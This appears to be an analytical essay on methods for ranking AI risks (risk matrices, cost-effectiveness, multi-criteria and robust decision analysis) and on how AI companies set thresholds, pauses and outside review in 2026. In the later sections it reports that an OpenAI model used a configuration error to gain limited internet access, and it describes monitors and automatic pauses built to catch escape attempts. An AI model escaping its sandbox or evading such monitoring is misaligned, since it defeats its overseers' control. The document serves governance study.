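Matrices have poor resolution. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls *range compression*. Here, all three risks are rated "medium". The cell that holds the pandemic also covers a one-in-a-million chance of 200,000 deaths, with an expected harm of 0.2 deaths, and a 0.09% chance of a billion deaths, with an expected harm of 900,000 deaths.

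They can also rank a risk with lower expected harm above one with higher expected harm. On this grid, a 0.2% chance of 110,000 deaths is "high" and the pandemic is "medium", even though the expected harm is 220 deaths for the first and 500 for the pandemic.

Such errors are most common when severe harms are rare and mild ones are frequent, as is mostly the case with AI risks. The risks then lie along the matrix's diagonal, where the ratings distinguish least between them. Cox says a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because following it gives worse results than choosing at random.

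Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's mathematics, points out that many people assume a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking. Cox worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for this to be true even in the weak sense that every "high" risk is larger than every "low" one. One consequence is that no cell in the rarest band can be "high", however many people would die, because the band goes down to zero probability and each of its cells therefore includes risks with almost no expected harm. If the company changed the pandemic's cell to "high", a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths (0.1 expected deaths) would outrank a 5% chance of 900 deaths (45 expected deaths), which is rated "low".

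A company that uses a matrix to rate catastrophic risks must therefore either keep "high" out of the lowest-likelihood row, so the rarest disasters never get the top rating, or allow "high" there and rank some negligible risks above serious ones. More bands would help, but using a matrix with enough bands is close to calculating the risk directly.

People who fill in the matrix also introduce errors. A review in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* covered 30 oil-industry papers that recommend matrices and show them in use. Besides range compression, it lists *centring bias*, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, as a known flaw. If people never use the top or bottom band on either scale of a five-by-five matrix, they use only nine of its 25 cells.

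### In defence of the grid

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. Talbot still defends them because they keep a workshop on track and lead to robust discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". For example, someone who puts the cyberattack in the middle row has to explain why, and a colleague from a hospital may know that the backups don't work.

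In a later reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but thinks they apply to a poorly defined matrix used in isolation. Talbot argues that people in a real company also know where the inputs came from and can overrule a silly result. This is a fair reply to the claim that matrices always lead to bad decisions, but a weaker defence of the ratings, because it relies on people noticing when a rating is wrong, and the three "medium" ratings above don't look wrong. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

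Most of the benefits Talbot lists come from having people place risks on a chart together, which doesn't require coloured cells. The group could mark each risk as a point on two axes where every step is a factor of ten, and draw diagonal lines through points of equal expected harm. They would have the same argument about the hospital's backups, and could then read the ranking from the chart. A matrix with ratings is good enough for a first pass through a long register, to separate risks that need analysis from those that plainly don't, but it shouldn't be used to choose between risks near the top.

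### Harm averted per dollar

The metrics described so far rank risks by size, but a company deciding where to spend money needs to know how much of each risk the money would remove. Cox also makes this objection to risk matrices, because their ratings contain no information about cost.

Suppose $10 million would halve risk A, halve risk B, or cut risk C by 5%. The reduction in C is small because the model could cause a pandemic in many ways and the cheap safeguards are already in place.

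- A: 200 × 50% = 100 lives a year, at $100,000 each
- B: 100 × 50% = 50 lives a year, at $200,000 each
- C: 500 × 5% = 25 lives a year, at $400,000 each

The order is now A, B, C. Spending on C, the largest risk, reduces risk the least for the money. C would move to the top if the same money could remove more than 20% of it, so the company needs to know how well the safeguards work more than it needs a better estimate of the total.

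The order also changes as the company spends money. If a second $10 million spent on A would halve the remaining risk, it would save 50 lives, the same as the first $10 million spent on B. After $20 million on A and $10 million on B, another $10 million would save 25 lives whether the company spent it on A, B or C. The metric therefore ranks projects rather than risks. Ranking projects also solves the problem of the ten pandemic routes, because a safeguard that works against all ten is credited with the lives it saves across all ten.

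Harm averted per dollar is the best guide to spending a fixed safety budget, but a company can misuse it by leaving out expensive options. Suppose removing the model's advanced biology skills would eliminate C, saving 500 lives, and cost $40 million a year in lost sales. That is 125 lives for every $10 million, more than any project above. A safety team that can only spend its own budget would never consider this option.

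A company also can't use the metric to justify a risk that is over its limit. If the company has promised to keep the chance of any disaster on the scale of C below 0.001%, it can't exceed that limit on the grounds that medical filters save lives more cheaply.

### Harms with no common unit

All of these calculations give zero to a harm that kills nobody. Take a fourth risk, D, a hiring tool that wrongly keeps 30,000 older applicants off shortlists each year. To rank it against the others, a company can use *multi-criteria analysis*. It chooses the criteria, scores every risk from 0 to 100 on each one, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the results:

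total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The weights sum to 1. With two criteria, lives and fair treatment, the scores might look like this. (A gets 30 for fair treatment because the bad advice mostly reaches people who can't afford a doctor.)

| Risk | Lives | Fair treatment | Total if lives weigh 0.8 | Total if lives weigh 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Medical advice | 40 | 30 | 38 | 34 |
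| B. Cyberattack | 20 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| C. Pandemic | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| D. Hiring tool | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

C ranks first with the first set of weights and D with the second. The two tie at equal weights. A ranks above B whatever the weights are, because it scores higher on both criteria.

Weights are easy to choose carelessly. For example, giving lives and fairness equal weight on these scales equates 500 expected deaths with 30,000 wrongly rejected applicants, or one death with 60 rejections. Many people would refuse that trade if they saw it. It is better to ask people which trades they would accept and work out the weights from their answers. If the company later extends the scale to fit a risk with more expected deaths, it has to ask again.

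The method is worth the effort when the harms differ in kind and their ranking depends on values. It makes those values visible, so people outside the company can dispute them. It doesn't resolve the objection that rights shouldn't be traded against other goods at all. A company that accepts this objection could set aside part of its budget for reducing discrimination and keep the two lists separate.

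### When nobody can agree on the probabilities

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) published the conclusions of a meeting on risk tiers. The conclusions favour quantifying risks wherever modelling is possible, partly because numbers show whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood of a harm or its severity. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, they recommend working systematically through scenarios.

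One way to do that is *robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, developed for problems such as water supply in a changing climate. Analysts start with the options rather than a forecast. They calculate how each option would perform in many plausible futures, look for the futures in which it does badly, then use this to design an option that does tolerably well in most of them.

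Suppose experts put the chance of the pandemic anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1% a year and can't say which figures are more likely. The company has $10 million and can spend it all on medical advice, all on the pandemic, or half on each. The table gives the lives saved per year.

| Option | If C's chance is 0.001% | If it is 0.01% | If it is 0.1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
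| All on C | 2.5 | 25 | 250 | 97.5 |
| Half on each | 60 | 71 | 184 | 66 |

*Regret* is the gap between an option and the best one for that future. If the chance is 0.1%, a company that spent everything on medical advice saves 100 lives when it could have saved 250, so its regret is 150. (Half the money does slightly more than half as much for A, because the first dollars buy the most.)

An analyst who used only the middle estimate would spend everything on A. Splitting the money is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is never far from the best, so it is attractive if the company has no good reason to trust the middle estimate.

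The method's main weakness is that analysts have to choose which futures to include. Without the 0.1% column, spending everything on A is best in every remaining case, so its regret falls to zero. Leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the analysts are still judging likelihood, but less obviously. The method is most useful when a decision is hard to reverse and the options can be combined. It adds little if one option is best across the whole range.

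### Ranking in practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice leaves the choice of metric to each company. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format. Its examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a probability band paired with a band of damage in euros. A company could describe both the cyberattack and the pandemic as "unlikely" with "high" impact, which would hide that one is 100 times more likely and the other 500 times larger.

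China has moved towards grading risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework included only the idea of grading AI *systems*, and the second added principles for grading *risks*. In version 3.0, TC260 puts the grading principles in a separate appendix.

The three factors behind a grade (setting, capability and scale of use) are practical for a regulator that oversees thousands of products, because they can be checked without estimating a probability. But they measure exposure more than harm. A medical chatbot with 100 million users would stand out on setting and scale. One user is enough to cause the pandemic, so scale of use is of little help in grading that risk, and the grade would have to come from setting and capability.

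In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Chinese researchers Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tried scoring. They had human experts and AI work together to break down real security cases into a standard format, then used a modified version of DREAD, a scoring scheme from software security, to sort the main risks of language models into high, medium and low. Working from real cases makes the scores less arbitrary, but it helps little with a risk like C, which has no cases.

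In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to fix first. Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity so that developers and governments could discuss their severity in consistent terms. The draft has five bands, from "none" to "critical", and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

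Anthropic's scale avoids one of the faults of the priority number. It adds its scores, which on an exponential scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as long as a point means about the same increase on every score. Staff may raise a rating that seems too low but may not lower one. But such a scale ranks failures of a safeguard, not the risks behind them, so a company can use it to decide which of two jailbreaks to fix first, but not whether the people fixing them should work on medical advice instead.

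Expert surveys rank whole risks, usually by how worried respondents are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

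This kind of percentage counts the people whose concern passes a certain level, so someone who thinks an engineered virus would be a thousand times worse than false information still counts only once. The order therefore doesn't mean that the researchers expect false information to do more harm. Such a survey is good evidence of which risks experts take seriously, so it can help a company notice a risk missing from its list. For deciding what to fund, it would be more useful to ask the same experts how much of each risk another $10 million would remove.

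## What happens at a threshold, and who decides

A company that finds a risk over its limit has to respond, however low that risk ranks. Its policy should specify the response in advance, because the finding may come days before a planned launch.

### Ways to respond

AI companies used five main responses in 2026, listed here from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
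|---|---|---|
| More testing | OpenAI gathered more evidence on Astra's hacking abilities | Testing doesn't reduce the risk |
| Stronger safeguards | OpenAI monitored all work in which Astra used tools | The safeguards may not work as well as the company thinks |
| Restricted access | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | It helps only until someone else releases an equally capable model |
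| Delay | Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks | The date may arrive before the safeguards are ready |
| Halt | OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one type on hold | It is expensive, and rivals may carry on |

OpenAI combined several of these responses for Astra. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, extended its monitoring, and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Monitoring lets work continue, but OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

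Restricting access to a model preserves some of its benefits. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report in April on Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies so they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers caught up.

Unlike a delay, which ends on a set date, a halt ends when the company meets a condition. OpenAI's large run was to stay on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended. A complete commitment states the trigger, the response, the condition for ending the halt, and who confirms that the condition has been met. In the fraud example, it might read: "If the model fools 24% of volunteers, we will not release it until an outside firm finds that our filter blocks 90% of fraudulent requests." Without the outside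 firm, the company could declare its own filter good enough just before the launch.

### Why decide in advance

Suppose the company has no fixed trigger and decides case by case. By the earlier arithmetic, it should delay the release if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 9%, and its staff put the chance at 15%. The launch is a week away. One manager suggests that the volunteers were unusually gullible, another that the testers wrote better instructions than criminals would, and a third that banks are about to improve their checks. Each argument is plausible, and each lowers the estimate by a fifth:

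15% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 7.7%

The company releases the model without anyone having lied, but nobody looked for arguments against releasing it, such as that criminals have more time than testers do. If the company had set its threshold months earlier, people could have made the same arguments without knowing which ones would help the launch.

A company can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence. OpenAI treats a safety case as an aspiration because such arguments are hard to make as rigorous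 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A company that decides early may commit itself to the wrong thing. Anthropic, which published the first framework, came to believe it had done so.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's old policy used if-then commitments, under which the company had to have certain safeguards if a model passed a threshold, and it implied that it would pause without them. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by governments, for example, is now only a recommendation.

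Anthropic partly fills the gap with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search those records for worrying behaviour. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how the models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards relate to one another, and rate the overall risk.

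Anthropic thinks the old policy partly worked, because it pushed the company to build better classifiers against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It cites a RAND report that says stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

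Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives more weight to how the commitments affected judgement inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had passed one of the next thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost and, he believed, with little public benefit. This put staff under pressure to conclude that the model had not passed. Karnofsky doesn't think their decisions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also argues that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. Staff could work towards blocking requests for help with weapons, but they had no realistic plan for securing the company's systems against a determined government within a couple of years. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would probably look like a false alarm, because the company couldn't prove that the danger was real.

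The point about pressure is convincing, but it equally supports keeping the consequences of a bad result and having someone who wouldn't bear them measure the model. Karnofsky's point about unachievable targets is harder to answer, since a promise that a company can't keep protects nobody. Even so, Anthropic could have retained a commitment to pause when it lacked safeguards that it knew how to build.

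Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in a personal capacity, disliked the change at first and became more positive. They see three options that Anthropic had:

- It could keep the commitment and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.
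- It could drop the commitment openly and offer something else.

They prefer the last of these. They also value Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover some models that only staff can use and explain why the company went ahead. No other frontier company did this in a structured way.

Williams and Freund are most concerned about the loss of the commitment to pause. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They suggest some firm promises that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

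Critics of the change say that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. Such a promise is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. A company that drops it as that moment approaches looks much like the managers in the fraud example, who found good reasons to launch. Karnofsky answers that an open revision, made early and with reasons, does less damage than breaking the promise at the last minute. He is probably right, but the revision still does some damage. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it retained.

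### The delays of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three separate decisions.

| What Anthropic held back | Until when | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
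| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model by staff | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

Press accounts sometimes treated these decisions as one. Johnson wrote that the six weeks applied to a release, but the relevant paragraph, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), applies them to pretraining.

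No incident prompted the training delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The finding about the classifiers did, however, prompt the pause in releases.

The public evidence suggests that the delays were voluntary. Amodei's explanations for them don't mention a published threshold. Anthropic had said in a stock market filing on 10 November that its threshold for automated research was met, but under version 3.0 of its policy, this only committed the company to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals. The current version requires a delay only in situations that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy does require Anthropic to keep classifiers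 on models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, so a serious weakness in those classifiers could have forced a delay. But Amodei describes a standard that Anthropic believes more capable models need, not a breach of the policy.

Supporters can fairly say that Anthropic made real sacrifices without a rule forcing it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

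Critics thought Anthropic's steps to slow AI development were far too small. One step, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), is an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level, a figure Häggström uses for illustration, the waits would add 84 days in total. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggests that the wait should eventually be perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations.

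In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

OpenAI published its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one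 of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

The automatic pause is an if-then commitment on a small scale. It takes effect before anyone can rationalise continuing, and OpenAI can test it by having models try to escape. But it responds only to behaviour that a monitor can detect, so the company can't use it to judge whether a model is too capable to train at all.

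Few of the year's pauses came from a capability threshold alone. OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face and the preliminary finding about Astra. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's pause of several weeks that summer followed two incidents. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, less than two months after removing all mention of cyber operations from its policy. Anthropic could cite that case as proof that judgement catches dangers that thresholds miss, but it is also evidence that Anthropic had left out a threshold, and without one the next such decision may depend on who is in charge.

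### Who checks

The people who assess risk at an AI company usually can't stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, decide whether to accept its advice. A committee of the board oversees their decision.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review its Risk Reports. These experts see a full or nearly full version and publish their assessment. The review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic decides that it has redacted the report significantly. Each year, a separate outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a report on time, but not that the report's conclusion was correct.

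Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they see more than outside evaluators. Anthropic has given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. An embedded evaluator can notice a problem before the company decides what to disclose. METR could not do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because it investigated afterwards. But embedded evaluators cannot block a release, and a company that invited them voluntarily could stop inviting them.

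California's SB 53 makes some disclosure compulsory. Besides following its published framework, a large developer has to:

- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
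- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. However, it doesn't test whether a company's commitments are strict enough. A developer whose model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reason and remain within the law.

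OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it covers those requirements in a separate document. A regulator may find the voluntary practices harder to enforce.

### Who should set the limit

The argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they see a model's abilities first and can replace a test as soon as it stops being informative. OpenAI reached its preliminary view on Astra within days of the evaluations, and no legislature works that fast. But setting a limit also requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, which expertise in AI can't settle. In the fraud example, analysts worked out that $100 million of added losses corresponds to fooling 16.7% of employees, but their expertise doesn't show that $100 million is an acceptable amount for other people to lose. The company that picks the figure also profits from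 the model.

Companies could set limits together, which would weaken the excuse that stopping alone achieves nothing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits on their models' measured progress. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of the measures would be *pretraining loss*, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For example, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a model could become much more capable during that stage without crossing the limit. A voluntary agreement would also not bind companies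 that didn't join.

Governments have a better claim than companies do to decide how much risk the public should bear. They already do so for aircraft and nuclear plants, voters can remove them, and their rules bind every company in the country. Some companies now support a larger government role. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Amodei suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. He would rather stop models that lack matching safeguards than limit computing power for research, because a company could then continue by making its model safer. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

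Governments can be slow, but they can also act abruptly and without a clear standard. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the grounds as undefined national security concerns. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* says the administration blamed a jailbreak and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. The danger may have been real, but developers cannot prepare for an unwritten limit. This is a good argument for requiring a government to publish its criteria and reasons and to allow appeals, but a poor one for leaving the decision to the companies.

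The third candidate is the public, on the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Elections give only a rough answer. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI in the November midterms, but a vote for a candidate doesn't show what chance of catastrophe the voter would accept. A panel could give a more precise answer. Suppose 100 people chosen by lot spend several weekends questioning experts, then each state the highest yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic they would accept in return for faster medical research. Ten say 1 in 10,000, 35 say 1 in 100,000, 40 say 1 in a million, and 15 would accept none. The median answer is 1 in a million, and the members' reasons would show which benefits mattered to them.

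Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing can influence that result. The 15 who refused have not consented just because others did, and people in other countries were not on the panel, although a pandemic would affect them too. Majority decisions about power stations raise the same consent problem on a smaller scale. A panel is still a better source than a company for what people consider a fair trade-off, as long as nobody expects it to judge whether a model meets the limit.

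The strongest arrangement would therefore have panels advise on the trade-offs, governments set the limit in law, and companies work out which capabilities would breach it. This last step needs as much scrutiny as the first two, because a company could meet a strict limit on paper by assuming, for example, that banks stop 95% of fraudulent payments when the true figure is 80%. Outside evaluators would have to check such assumptions as well as the model's test scores.
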